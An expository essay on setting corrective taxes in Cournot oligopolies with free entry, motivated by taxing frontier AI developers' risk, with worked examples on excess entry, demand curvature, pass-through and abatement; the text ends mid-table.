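# Corrective taxes in Cournot oligopoly with free entry, and what they imply for taxing AI risk

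## Corrective taxes, market power and free entry

A corrective tax is a charge on an activity that harms people who take no part in it, such as a factory's neighbours. The textbook rate, which assumes that no seller is large enough to influence the price, equals marginal damage, the harm to outsiders from one more unit of the activity. If an extra unit does 20 of harm, the tax is 20. But many harmful industries consist of a few large firms, and a regulator there must still decide whether to set the tax at, below or above 20.

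This question is especially acute for frontier AI developers, the firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. A developer spends heavily on training before it sells anything, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Few firms can afford the initial expense. If their models put outsiders at risk, a tax on that risk would fall on a small group of firms with some power over their own prices, and would also affect how many stay in business. Economists developed most of the relevant theory with polluters in mind.

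### The tax when no seller has market power

The idea goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, and economists call a tax equal to marginal damage a Pigouvian tax. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* quotes Pigou's argument that self-interest evens out the private returns on resources across their different uses. This serves society only where private and social returns are equal. A producer whose costs leave out the harm it does to others earns a private return above the social return, and so produces too much.

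Under perfect competition, each firm is so small that it treats the market price as given. It expands until the cost of its last unit equals the price it keeps after tax, as CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* explains. Ignoring fixed costs for now, suppose that buyers demand a total quantity Q at price P = 100 − Q, and that each unit costs c = 20 to make and does d = 20 of harm. Without a tax, competition drives the price down to 20 and firms sell 80 units. The last unit is worth 20 to its buyer but costs society 40. A tax of 20 per unit raises the price to 40 and cuts sales to 60, so every unit still sold is worth at least its full cost. Welfare, measured as the value buyers place on the goods minus production costs and harm, rises from 1,600 to 1,800. The tax payments cancel out in this calculation because the treasury receives what firms and their customers pay.

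Fullerton (2001) stresses that a Pigouvian tax, strictly defined, falls on the pollutant rather than the product. The two taxes are equivalent in this example because every unit of output does the same harm. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, questioned whether a per-unit tax is enough once firms have time to enter and leave, even if those firms are price takers. Their remedy adds a subsidy.

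### A monopolist already sells too little

A monopolist must lower its price on every unit to sell one more, so it sells less than a competitive industry would. In the example, an untaxed monopolist sells 40 units at a price of 60, while the right amount, counting the harm, is still 60 units. Welfare happens to be 1,600 under both untaxed monopoly and untaxed competition, because monopoly output is 20 units too low and competitive output is 20 units too high. If the monopolist pays the textbook tax of 20, its sales fall to 30 and welfare falls to 1,350, because buyers valued the ten lost units at between 60 and 70 each, and each cost society only 40.

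James Buchanan made this argument in 1969, and A. H. Barnett derived the corresponding tax formula in 1980. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, restates it, and in the notation used here it reads

t = d − m × (dQ/dE).

Here t is the tax, and m is the unit margin, which is price minus unit cost minus tax. The last term is the output lost for each unit of emissions E that the tax removes. If a firm can respond by cleaning up its process, it loses little output, so its tax can stay close to d. If it can reduce harm only by selling less, it loses one unit of output per unit of harm avoided, and the formula becomes t = d − m.

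For the monopolist in the example, this comes to 20 − 60 = −40, a subsidy of 40 per unit to a firm that does harm. The tax becomes positive if the harm is large enough. If each unit did 60 of harm, the right output would be 20 units, and a tax of 40 per unit would produce it. That tax is still 20 less than the harm per unit.

A regulator with a second tool would not subsidise a polluter, because it could use price regulation to deal with the monopoly and the tax to deal with the harm. The formula is for a regulator that has only the tax. Economists call this kind of reasoning "second-best". When one market failure has to stay, a policy that would be right without it may do damage, because the policy affects both failures at once. A second-best tax is the best tax available when a second market failure has no instrument of its own.

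### Cournot competition and free entry

Most concentrated industries have several firms, and the usual model of them is Cournot's. Each firm chooses a quantity, taking the others' quantities as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Like a monopolist, each firm considers that an extra unit lowers the price on the units it already sells, but it ignores the lower price that its rivals receive. Together, the firms therefore sell more than a monopolist would and less than price-takers would.

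The arithmetic is short. An extra unit brings the firm its margin, P − 20 when there is no tax, and lowers the price by 1 on each of the q units it sells. It stops expanding where the two are equal, at P − 20 = q. With n identical firms the price is 100 − nq, which gives

q = 80/(n + 1).

One firm sells 40 units, three firms sell 20 each, and seven sell 10 each.

If the number of firms is fixed, the monopoly formula still applies. Simpson shows this for two identical firms and notes that the gap between tax and harm is smaller than under monopoly, because competition has already narrowed the margin. In the running example with d = 20, the best tax is zero with three firms and about 11.4 with seven. These results alone would suggest that a concentrated industry should always be taxed at less than the harm it causes. But Simpson thought it nearly impossible to establish which circumstances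 apply in a particular industry, and suggested that the plain Pigouvian tax may be the best rule in practice. That suggestion rests on his judgement about what regulators can know rather than on a proof from his model.

The discount is also calculated for a fixed number of firms, but over long periods firms enter and leave. The fixed cost F, which a firm must pay to operate however much it sells, limits how many enter. Models of entry usually have two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay F, foreseeing the outcome of the second stage, in which those that have paid choose their quantities. Under free entry, firms keep entering until the last one just covers its costs.

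With F = 100 and no harm or tax, each firm earns q² − 100, because its margin equals q. Profit is zero when q = 10, which happens with seven firms. Together they sell 70 units at a price of 30. An eighth firm would reduce each firm's output to below 9 units, and every firm would lose money. The price is 50 per cent above unit cost, but the margin of 10 on each firm's 10 units exactly covers the fixed cost. (Profit here counts a normal return to the owners as a cost.) With free entry, the margin is therefore the fixed cost spread over the units each firm sells, m = F/q.

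### Why free entry brings in too many firms

In *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry*, von Weizsäcker (1980) called economists' long-held presumption that free entry serves the public incautious. He showed that when firms have economies of scale, more protection for incumbents raises welfare in some plausible cases. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) then isolated the reason in *Free entry and social inefficiency*.

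They imagine a planner who can choose how many firms enter and has no say over what the firms do once they are in. This is second-best reasoning again. It has a legal rationale as well as a practical one, since firms that hold back from price competition because each foresees retaliation break no law so long as each decides alone. For the running example, still without harm or tax, the planner's options look like this:

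| Firms | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 611 | 2,644 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 156 | 2,672 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 78 | 2,611 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 31.4 | 31 | 2,535 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 2,450 |

Welfare is highest with three firms, at 2,700. Free entry leads to seven firms and welfare of 2,450. Buyers are better off with seven firms because the price is 30 instead of 40, but their gain of 650 is smaller than the 900 in profit that firms lose.

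The fourth firm enters because it sells 16 units and earns 156 after paying its fixed cost of 100. The three existing firms each cut output from 20 units to 16, so 12 of the entrant's 16 units replace units they would have sold, and buyers get only 4 more. Those 4 units are worth 38 each on average and cost 20 each to make, a gain of 72, which is 28 less than the entrant's fixed cost, so society is 28 worse off. The loss is much larger when the seventh firm enters, because it pays the same fixed cost but adds only about 1.4 units, worth about 15 more in total than they cost to make.

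Mankiw and Whinston call this the business-stealing effect. Business stealing, as the term is used here, is the part of an entrant's sales that it takes from existing firms and that adds nothing to total output. In the notation above, a small increase in the number of firms changes welfare by

dW/dn = (profit of the entrant) + n × m × (dq/dn).

The first term is the entrant's profit, which is all the entrant considers. The second is the margin lost on sales that the other firms give up, and it is negative whenever entry makes existing firms produce less. With three firms, the entrant's profit is 300 and the second term is −300, so the sum is zero and the planner would stop there. Firms keep entering until profit reaches zero, which happens at seven firms, where the second term is −87.5.

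According to the excess entry theorem, free entry brings in more firms than the planner would choose if all firms make the same product and, as firms enter, total output rises, output per firm falls, and price stays above marginal cost. The last condition matters as much as entrants taking sales from existing firms. If firms priced at marginal cost, these lost sales would cause no social loss, and free entry would produce exactly the right number of firms.

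The proof does not depend on Cournot behaviour. If the firms in the example formed a cartel and held total output at the monopoly level of 40, they would earn 1,600 before fixed costs. That would cover the fixed costs of sixteen firms at 100 each, so sixteen would enter. One firm could produce the same output, so the fixed costs of the other fifteen would be wasted.

The result also holds for a more powerful planner. Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, compared free entry with the choices of two planners, one that can only regulate the number of firms and a stronger one that can also make them price at marginal cost. Free entry produced too many firms by either standard. In the running example, the stronger planner would want a single firm selling 80 units at a price of 20, with its fixed cost covered from elsewhere. Welfare would then be 3,100.

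Excess entry causes a smaller welfare loss than the number of extra firms suggests. With linear demand, Mankiw and Whinston find that seven firms enter where three would be best, thirteen where five would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be best. The welfare losses are 7.8, 5.2 and 3.8 per cent of the area between the demand curve and marginal cost. (The first case is the running example, where the loss is 250 out of 3,200.) The loss shrinks in these cases as the number of excess firms grows. If competition pushes price towards cost as more firms enter, the loss vanishes as fixed costs approach zero. Excess entry does the most harm in industries with high fixed costs and few firms.

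They are also the ones where it starts to matter that the number of firms must be whole. A monopolist never collects all the value it creates for its customers, so sometimes nobody enters a market that ought to have one firm. Mankiw and Whinston prove that, under their conditions, free entry produces at most one firm too few. But the loss from that one missing firm can be large. In one of their examples, a second firm stays out because its entry would drive the price down to cost, and society loses close to a quarter of the potential surplus.

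Later work has mostly extended the theorem. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend it to firms with limited increasing returns in production. They also confirm that too few firms enter if a newcomer leads its rivals to produce more. Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly*, assume that each firm's costs are private and find that a positive but not too large cost of entry still raises total welfare. The most serious exception is product variety, because an entrant with a new product creates value it does not capture as profit.

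Mankiw and Whinston suggest an entry tax, such as a licensing fee, and warn that removing existing restrictions on entry may lower welfare, but they say little more about policy. Goerke (2016), in *Tax Evasion in a Cournot Oligopoly with Endogenous Entry*, observes that the theorem's policy implications have received far less attention than its robustness. These implications call for care because, as Rasmusen (1996) remarks in a review of a book by Suzumura, whatever the social merits of restricting entry, the most likely motive for it in practice is the self-interest of incumbents and politicians.

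A regulator who wants to tax harm in such an industry faces two opposing arguments. Firms with market power sell too little, which favours a tax below marginal damage. But free entry brings in too many firms, which favours a higher tax because taxes discourage entry. Each firm that stays out saves its whole fixed cost, while the remaining firms make up most of its lost sales. This saving comes on top of the harm avoided, and Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1994), in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, found that the best tax could exceed marginal damage. A per-unit tax is a cruder tool than choosing the number of firms directly, because it also raises the price buyers pay. Still, it is natural to conjecture that if entry is excessive, the tax should exceed marginal damage.

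## Finding the tax when firms can enter and leave

Calculating the best tax directly shows when that conjecture holds. The regulator's only tool is a tax per unit of the harmful activity, which it announces before firms decide whether to enter and then compete in Cournot fashion. All firms are identical and make the same product. The best tax depends on how much each firm sells and how many firms enter. It is easiest to work through the output decision first and then add entry.

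### The rule for a fixed number of firms

Suppose that n firms operate and that nobody can join them or leave. Their fixed costs are then the same whatever the tax, so the regulator only has to get total output right. One more unit is worth P to its buyer, costs c to make and does d of harm. Output is right when

P = c + d.

A Cournot firm also counts the lower price it gets on the q units it already sells. Write P' for the slope of the demand curve, meaning the change in price when total output rises by one unit. It is a negative number. The firm therefore gains P + P'q from the extra unit and pays c + t for it, and it stops expanding where

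P + P'q = c + t.

Subtracting the regulator's condition from the firm's leaves P'q = t − d, or

t = d + P'q.

The firm's condition also shows that the unit margin, m = P − c − t, equals −P'q. So the rule is t = d − m, the monopoly formula from the previous section applied to n firms. The price should exceed the cost of making a unit by d. The firms' margin covers part of that gap, and the tax covers the rest.

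With five firms in the running example and d = 20, the optimal total output is 60 units, at a price of 40. Each firm sells 12 units, and because the demand curve has a slope of −1, its margin is also 12. The tax is therefore 20 − 12 = 8. Welfare is 1,300, compared with 1,250 if the regulator charged the same five firms the full 20.

But each firm now earns 144 before its fixed cost of 100, which leaves it a profit of 44. Park and Lee (2010), in *Two-Part Tax for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Entry*, derive the same expression for the tax and point out that, even at the socially best number of firms, it leaves each firm a profit, which attracts more entrants unless the regulator also charges an entry fee. In the example, a sixth firm would enter, sell about 10.3 units and make a profit of about 6. Total output would rise only from 60 to 61.7, while society paid another fixed cost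 of 100. Welfare would fall to about 1,199, lower than if the regulator had ignored market power and set the tax at 20.

### Adding the zero-profit condition

Under free entry, the tax changes both each firm's output and the number of firms. To state the general formula, which covers any link between output and harm, let C be a firm's total cost, including its fixed cost, and let e be its harmful activity, such as tonnes emitted. The tax t now falls on each unit of e, and total harmful activity is E = ne. C' and e' are the cost and harmful activity added by the firm's last unit of output.

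If a small change in the tax alters output per firm by dq and the number of firms by dn, welfare changes by

dW = n(P − C' − de')dq + (Pq − C − de)dn,

where d inside the brackets is marginal damage. The first bracket is the social gain when an existing firm makes one more unit, and the second is the social gain from one more firm. The firms' own behaviour pins down both. A firm chooses its output so that P − C' = te' − P'q, and entry continues until profit is zero, so that Pq − C = te. Substituting these gives

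dW = (t − d)dE − nP'q dq.

At the best tax a small change makes no difference to welfare, which means that

t − d = nP'q × (dq/dt)/(dE/dt).

This formula is standard in the free-entry literature. The slope P' is negative, and so is dE/dt if a higher tax reduces the harmful activity E. The right-hand side then has the same sign as dq/dt, so the tax should exceed marginal damage exactly when a higher tax makes the surviving firms larger. The tax should be below marginal damage if a higher tax makes them smaller, and equal to it if their size doesn't change.

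Firm size matters so much because of fixed costs. With constant unit cost, the break-even margin is F/q, as before. If every firm grows a little, the fixed cost per unit falls, and the total saving across the industry's output is −nP'q dq. If raising the tax produces this saving, the regulator should set the tax somewhat above the harm. The number of firms also affects welfare, but it needs no separate term because firms enter until the private gain from operating just covers a firm's costs and tax bill.

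A higher tax has two opposing effects on the size of a firm. Each firm cuts its output because every unit costs more to sell. But the industry then makes losses, so some firms leave and the survivors gain part of their sales.

### How the shape of demand settles it

Now suppose again that every unit of output does the same harm, so that E can be measured by total output Q, and that unit cost is constant. The firm's margin is −P'q, and its margin times its sales must cover F, so

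−P'q² = F.

Neither the tax nor unit cost appears in this equation. A firm's break-even size depends only on its fixed cost and on how steep the demand curve is at the industry's equilibrium output. The steeper the curve, the more a firm's output affects the price, so the firm earns a wider margin and can break even on fewer sales.

A tax raises the price and lowers total output. If the demand curve is straight, its slope does not change, and surviving firms stay the same size. If the inverse demand curve is concave, it is flatter at the higher price, so margins narrow and only larger firms can cover their fixed costs. If it is convex, it is steeper there, which lets smaller firms survive.

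Demand curvature, ε = −QP''/P', measures this effect. P'' is the rate at which the slope itself changes. When total output falls by 1 per cent, the demand curve becomes steeper by ε per cent (or flatter, if ε is negative). Since P'q² has to stay the same, q² falls by ε per cent and q by half of that. In the notation of the general formula, dq/dQ = ε/(2n). Putting this in place of (dq/dt)/(dE/dt) gives

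t = d − (ε/2)m.

The tax equals marginal damage when demand is linear, exceeds it when demand is concave, and is below it when demand is convex. When ε reaches 2, the tax is below marginal damage by the whole margin, as it is when the number of firms is fixed.

Lee (1999), in *Optimal Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Market Structure*, showed for output taxes and general functional forms that the second-best tax may be less than, equal to or greater than marginal damage, depending on the curvature of demand. He also found that the number of firms under free entry may differ from the best number. Requate (2005), in *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition*, surveyed the theory across market structures from monopoly to price-setting duopoly, including Cournot oligopoly with free entry, where the result for the tax is the same. The factor of one half applies when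 unit costs are constant. If a firm's marginal cost rises with its output, the factor is smaller and the tax stays closer to marginal damage.

### Three worked cases

Three examples, calculated here from the same model, show how much the best tax can vary between industries. In each, marginal damage is 20, and the best tax results in a price of 50, total output of 50 and a unit margin of 10. A regulator who looked only at prices, margins and harm could not tell the industries apart. The last two columns give the rise in welfare compared with no tax.

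| Demand | ε | c | F | Best tax | Firms | Output per firm | Gain from a tax of 20 | Gain from the best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: P = 100 − Q | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Concave: P = 100 − Q²/50 | −1 | 15 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 128 | 134 |
| Unit-elastic: P = 2500/Q | 2 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 56 | 114 |

In the running example, the straight-demand industry, each firm breaks even at 10 units whatever the tax, so the number of firms is 7 − t/10. For the industry to sell ten more units, another firm has to enter. Each of those units costs society 50, made up of 20 in production, 20 in harm and 10 in the new firm's fixed cost. With a tax of 20, the price is also 50, so buyers pay the full long-run cost of what they buy.

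In the concave case the slope of the demand curve is −Q/25, and the break-even condition is Qq² = 1,250. With a tax of 20 the industry would have about 10.7 firms selling 4.89 units each. The number of firms can be fractional in this model, as in most of this literature. Raising the tax to 25 reduces the number of firms to ten and raises output per firm to 5. The larger firms spread their fixed costs over more units, which justifies the extra 5 of tax. The gain is small, though, because a tax of 20 already achieves about 96 per cent of what the best tax could.

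With unit-elastic demand, buyers spend the same total amount, here 2,500, whatever the price. Each firm's margin per unit is the price divided by the number of firms, so its total margin is 2,500/n². This equals the fixed cost of 100 when n = 5, so five firms operate at any tax. The rule for a fixed number of firms, t = d − m, therefore applies and gives a tax of 10. A tax of 20 would raise the price to 62.5 and cut each firm's sales from 10 units to 8. The same five fixed costs would then be spread over fewer units, and about half of the possible gain from taxing would be lost.

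If demand is more convex still, with a constant price elasticity below one, ε is above 2 and a higher tax *raises* the number of firms, because the price rises so much that the industry's margins can support another entrant. The best tax is then even lower than the one given by the fixed-number rule.

### Why excess entry does not justify a higher tax by itself

Many economists have used excess entry to explain why the best tax can exceed marginal damage. In *The Design of Emission Taxes in Markets with New Firm Acquisitions*, Gautier and Fikru (2024) write that a higher emission tax controls excess entry while addressing the damage from pollution. In their model, an established firm also buys some of the new firms, and under some conditions the profit from those purchases raises the best tax further.

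The straight-demand case is a good test of the excess-entry explanation, because entry there is excessive but the best single tax is still 20, equal to the harm. If a planner chose the number of firms with the tax kept at 20, the gain from a small increase in n would be 3,600/(n + 1)³ − 100, which is zero at about 2.3 firms. Free entry brings in five. Welfare would be 1,400 with two firms, compared with 1,250 with five.

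Removing one firm in two different ways shows why. Suppose the planner closes the fifth firm and leaves the tax at 20. The other four each expand from 10 units to 12, so total output falls by only 2 units. Those units were worth 51 each on average and cost society 40 each in production and harm, so society loses 22 by giving them up. It also saves the fifth firm's fixed cost of 100, for a net gain of 78.

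Now suppose the regulator drives out the fifth firm by raising the tax to 30. With one fewer competitor, each remaining firm would sell more, but the higher tax makes each sale less profitable. With linear demand the two effects cancel, so each firm still sells 10 units. Total output falls by 10 units, which were worth 55 each on average and cost society 40 each, a loss of 150. The exit saves only 100 in fixed cost, so society is 50 worse off. Cournot firms already restrict output, and a tax that drives out a competitor reduces it further.

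At a tax of 20, the loss and the saving from a very small tax increase are equal. The last unit sold is worth 50 and costs society 40 apart from fixed costs, so giving it up loses 10, but it also saves 10 in fixed costs. Xu and Lee (2018), in *Environmental policies with excess burden of taxation in free-entry mixed markets*, describe the same offset when they summarise the early free-entry papers. They say that the tax's effects on each firm's output and on the number of firms cancel out, so the tax should equal marginal damage. That summary fits straight-line demand. Lee's result is more general, and Xu and Lee note that in later work the answer depends on demand curvature, among other things.

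The other two industries also have excess entry. With the tax held at its best level in each, the planner would want about 3.9 firms instead of ten in the concave case and about 2.8 instead of five in the unit-elastic case. All three industries have at least one and a half times as many firms as they should, but their best taxes are 20, 25 and 10. A regulator who knows only that an industry has too many firms can't tell whether the tax should be above or below marginal damage. The regulator also has to know whether the tax would make the remaining firms larger.

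This does not contradict Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, because firms in their model can also clean up their pollution, so a tax affects cleanup as well as output and entry.

### Setting the tax before or after firms enter

The free-entry rule assumes that firms see the tax before they enter and believe it will last, which may be a strong assumption. Once firms have entered and paid their fixed costs, their number is settled, so a regulator that wants the best outcome from then on will be tempted to use the fixed-number rule instead. It will see that market power is keeping output too low and cut the tax.

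Firms can foresee this. In the running example, a regulator that waits will set t = 20 − 60/n for whatever number of firms it finds, so total output will be 60 and each firm will sell 60/n units. Firms enter until each sells the break-even quantity of 10, which happens with six firms. The tax is then 10, half the harm, and welfare is 1,200. A regulator that could commit in advance to a tax of 20 would have had five firms and welfare of 1,250.

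Xu and Lee compare setting the tax before and after entry in a market where a state-owned firm competes with private entrants. If raising public revenue has no side costs, the best tax set before entry equals marginal damage in their model. The best tax set after entry is lower by an amount equal to one private firm's output, which, with their demand curve, is that firm's margin on its last unit. A regulator that sets the tax after entry therefore applies the rule for a fixed number of firms. When raising revenue elsewhere is costly enough, the best tax set after entry can be higher than the one set before. But setting the tax before entry gives higher welfare in every case they consider.

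### When firms come in whole numbers

The smooth formulas are least reliable in markets with a handful of firms, which is where regulators most want to use them. In the running example, the fifth firm just breaks even at a tax of exactly 20. At 20.01 it leaves, and the other four expand to nearly 12 units each. Welfare jumps from 1,250 to about 1,328 because the tiny tax increase removes a whole firm, giving the regulator most of the benefit of an entry limit.

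When the number of firms must be a whole number, the best tax is often just above the level at which a firm leaves. In the running example that level happens to be 20. If the fixed cost were 121 instead of 100, the smooth rule would still give 20, but the best tax would be just above 14, where the fifth firm leaves. Welfare would then be about 1,290, against 1,244 at a tax of 20. A regulator is unlikely to know firms' costs well enough to aim at such a threshold, and if it misses, it may keep the extra firm or drive out one too many. Still, the example shows that with four or five firms, a correction of a few units for demand curvature is smaller than the error from treating the number of firms as continuous.

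### Using pass-through as a test

Few regulators could say how curved a demand curve is, because they would need to know how its slope changes beyond the prices buyers have faced. Pass-through, the rise in price caused by a one-unit rise in the tax, is easier to observe, and regulators can infer the curvature from it once firms have had time to enter and leave.

Under free entry, the price equals average cost including the tax, P = c + F/q + t. If the tax rises by 1 and the price eventually rises by more than 1, the average cost of production must have gone up. With constant unit cost, this happens only if each firm produces less, so that each unit carries more of the fixed cost. The tax should then be below marginal damage. If the price rises by less than 1, each firm produces more, and the tax should be above marginal damage.

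The exact relation, again worked out here from the model, follows from the break-even condition. A rise in the price of 1 changes the margin by ε/(2n), so the price rises by the tax plus ε/(2n) of its own increase. Solving for the whole increase gives

long-run pass-through = 2n/(2n − ε).

It is 1 for straight demand, about 0.95 in the concave case and 1.25 in the unit-elastic one. Writing ρ for long-run pass-through, the curvature rule becomes

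t = d − nm(ρ − 1)/ρ.

For the unit-elastic industry this is 20 − 5 × 10 × 0.25/1.25 = 10, as before. The formula requires only the harm, the number of firms, their margin and how the price responded to past taxes or other costs that affected every firm equally. It assumes that harm is proportional to output.

The number of firms multiplies any error in the pass-through estimate. With ten firms and a margin of 10, a pass-through of 0.95 implies a tax of about 25, and a pass-through of 1.05 implies a tax of about 15. Few studies of real prices could reliably distinguish those two pass-through rates. The test is more useful when pass-through is far from one or when there are very few firms, although the whole-number problem is also worst when there are very few firms.

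Measured pass-through also depends on how long the regulator waits. While the number of firms is fixed, pass-through in the same model is n/(n + 1 − ε), which is below one for linear demand. Suppose the regulator introduces a tax of 20 in the running example, where seven firms had been selling at a price of 30. At first all seven stay, and the price rises to 47.5, a pass-through of about 0.88. Each firm is now losing about 44. Two eventually leave, and the price settles at 50, so the whole tax has passed through. A regulator that measured the price in the first year would conclude that the tax should exceed marginal damage, when the two should be equal in this industry. For any demand curve with ε between 0 and 1, the early figure implies a tax above marginal damage, even though the long-run figure implies one below it.

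## Allowing for how harm arises and how firms reduce it

The rule t = d − (ε/2)m assumes that every unit of output does the same harm, so that a firm can do less harm only by selling less. Most polluters can also spend money on abatement, such as fitting filters, changing fuels or redesigning a process. Harm can also rise faster or slower than output, and a firm may do some harm however little it sells. These details affect the tax because they change how large a firm must be to survive.

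### The claim that the tax can exceed the harm

The best-known case for a tax above marginal damage comes from Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1995), who compared emission taxes in an oligopoly with a fixed number of firms and in one with free entry. With free entry, the best tax could exceed marginal damage, contrary to what economists expected of imperfect competition. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008), in *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization*, report that the government in this model sets the tax before firms enter, as in the previous section. Long and Soubeyran (2002), in *Selective Penalization Of Polluters*, add that the firms are identical and have fixed costs. They attribute the high tax to free entry, which may bring in too many firms.

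As the running example showed, excess entry doesn't by itself justify a tax above the harm. Schoonbeek and de Vries's model supports this. In it, a monopolist faces one possible entrant, demand is linear, and neither firm can clean up its emissions. When a unit of emissions does 1.40 of harm in their numerical example, the government can accept two firms and charge 0.43, or keep the entrant out by charging 1.33. It prefers to keep the entrant out because welfare is slightly higher, at 6.45 instead of 6.41. The monopolist also prefers this, because its profit is 4.50 instead of 4.21 despite the higher tax. But even the tax that blocks entry is below the harm. Schoonbeek and de Vries remark that such a tax can exceed the harm when the entrant's fixed cost is small. By their thresholds, though, the government would then do better to let the entrant in.

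If demand is linear and we ignore the requirement that the number of firms be a whole number, the best tax can exceed the harm only if harm is not proportional to output. In Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas's model, harm need not be proportional to output because firms can abate. Later accounts describe the model as having linear demand and a marginal cost of abatement that does not depend on output. That description fits two different kinds of abatement, which move the best tax in opposite directions.

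### Average and marginal emissions

A firm now pays a tax t on each unit of its emissions. Its total emissions are e, and each unit of emissions does harm d. If the tax rises by 1, the firm's costs rise by e, or by e/q for each unit it sells. (The firm has already chosen the cheapest mix of abatement and tax payments, so small adjustments save it almost nothing.) The cost of its last unit of output rises by a different amount, g, which is the emissions that this unit adds once the firm has adjusted its abatement.

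The average, e/q, determines how many firms have to leave before the rest break even. The marginal figure, g, determines how far each remaining firm cuts its sales. With straight demand and free entry, the two combine into

dq/dt = (e/q − g)/k.

Here k is positive and equals twice the steepness of the demand curve plus the slope of the firm's marginal cost, including the tax. Surviving firms grow if the tax adds more to average cost than to marginal cost, and shrink if it adds less. As long as a higher tax lowers total emissions, the general free-entry formula implies that the best tax is above marginal damage when surviving firms grow and below it when they shrink.

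This covers many technologies. In *Emissions taxes and product differentiation in the presence of foreign firms*, Gautier writes a firm's cost as a function of both its output and its emissions, so that cutting emissions at a given output costs money. His "pollution intensity coefficient" is the quantity g. In the simplest case, a cleaner fuel adds a little to the cost of every unit produced. Average and marginal emissions are then equal, firms stay the same size, and the tax should equal the harm, as it does without abatement.

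### Cleanup as a fixed outlay

Some abatement costs the same however much the firm sells. For example, a firm that redesigns its process pays for the design once, and every unit it makes is cleaner. Suppose demand is P = 96 − Q, unit cost is 20 and the fixed cost is 80. A firm can cut its emissions per unit from 1 to 1 − w by spending 500w².

The firm saves tq in tax for each unit increase in w, and the last increase costs it 1,000w, so it chooses w = tq/1000. Its margin on sales must cover both the fixed cost and the abatement outlay, which means that

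q² = 80 + 500w².

Without a tax, each firm spends nothing on abatement and breaks even at 8.9 units. With a tax of 20, each firm spends 20 to cut its emissions per unit by a fifth, and has to sell 10 units to cover a total outlay of 100. The price is 46 and there are five firms.

Average emissions are 0.8 per unit of output, but the last unit sold adds only 0.6 because abatement applies to the firm's whole output. Selling one more unit makes abatement slightly more worthwhile, and the resulting increase in w reduces the emissions of each of the ten units by 0.02. The tax therefore adds more to average cost than to marginal cost, and the surviving firms grow.

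To find the harm that would justify a tax of 20, consider a small increase. For each 1 added to the tax, output per firm rises by 0.125 and total emissions fall by about 1.165. The general formula then gives

t − d = 5 × 10 × 0.125/1.165 ≈ 5.4.

A tax of 20 is therefore best when marginal damage is about 14.6. As with concave demand, larger firms justify setting the tax above marginal damage, but a tax of 14.6 would achieve about 95 per cent of the gain.

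### Cleanup one unit at a time

A filter that catches pollution after it has formed works differently. Suppose each firm can remove a units of emissions at a cost of 5a², whatever its output, leaving emissions of e = q − a. Demand is P = 100 − Q, unit cost is 20 and the fixed cost is 120.

With a tax of 20, a firm removes units of emissions until the last one costs 20 to remove, which happens at a = 2. Removing both units costs 20 in total and saves 40 in tax, and the gain of 20 covers part of the firm's fixed cost. Its sales have to cover only the remaining 100, so it breaks even at 10 units of output instead of the 11 it needed without the tax. There are again five firms, and each emits 8 units.

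Here the tax makes the surviving firms smaller. The amount of emissions each firm removes depends only on the tax rate, so one more unit of output adds a full unit of emissions, while average emissions are 0.8 per unit. Raising the tax by 1 cuts each firm's output by 0.1 and total emissions by 1.32, so the best tax is below marginal damage. A tax of 20 is right when marginal damage is about 23.8.

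In both industries five firms sell 10 units each, emit 40 units in total and pay a tax of 20, but the harm that justifies the tax differs by more than 9. To set the tax, the regulator therefore needs to know how much firms have cut emissions and also whether large firms abate more cheaply per unit of output or each firm, whatever its size, has its own set of cheap reductions.

*Pollution Permits, Imperfect Competition and Abatement Technologies* finds a similar divide under cap-and-trade, which affects profits more in industries that clean up by changing the production process than in those that treat pollution at the end of the pipe. It concludes that a reserve of permits for new entrants is justified in process-changing industries. These two categories don't match the two examples exactly, since some process changes raise the cost of every unit instead of requiring a single outlay. But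 the gain of 20 on cheap removal shows how end-of-pipe treatment can reduce the loss of profit.

Conrad and Wang (1993), in *The effect of emission taxes and abatement subsidies on market structure*, found that taxing emissions and paying firms to abate change the structure of a polluting industry in opposite ways. With no policy, the industry in the filter example has about 6.3 firms and emits 69 units. If the government paid 20 for every unit removed and charged no tax, each firm would remove two units, as it does under the tax, but seven firms would operate and emissions would be 56. The subsidy and the tax give each firm the same incentive to remove a unit, but the tax also makes output more expensive to produce, which reduces the number of firms.

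### Harm that rises faster or slower than output

Even when firms can't abate, their emissions may not be proportional to output. A large plant may run more cleanly than a small one, or it may overwhelm a river that could absorb the waste of several small plants. Economists measure this by the output elasticity of emissions, μ, which is the percentage rise in a firm's emissions when its output rises by 1 per cent. If emissions are proportional to output, μ is 1. The last unit of output adds less to emissions than the average unit when μ is below 1, and more when μ is above 1.

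When demand is linear, comparing average and marginal emissions is enough to show that the tax should be higher than the harm if μ is below 1 and lower if μ is above 1. The table, calculated here from the model, compares two such industries with the earlier ones. In each of them, unit cost is 20, the demand curve has a slope of −1, and five firms sell 10 units each at a tax of 20. The last column gives the marginal damage at which 20 is the best tax.

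| How harm arises | Price at which sales are zero | F | Average emissions per unit | Emissions added by last unit | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Reduced by a fixed outlay | 96 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| Removed unit by unit | 100 | 120 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 23.8 |
| Slower than output, μ = 0.8 | 96 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 14.0 |
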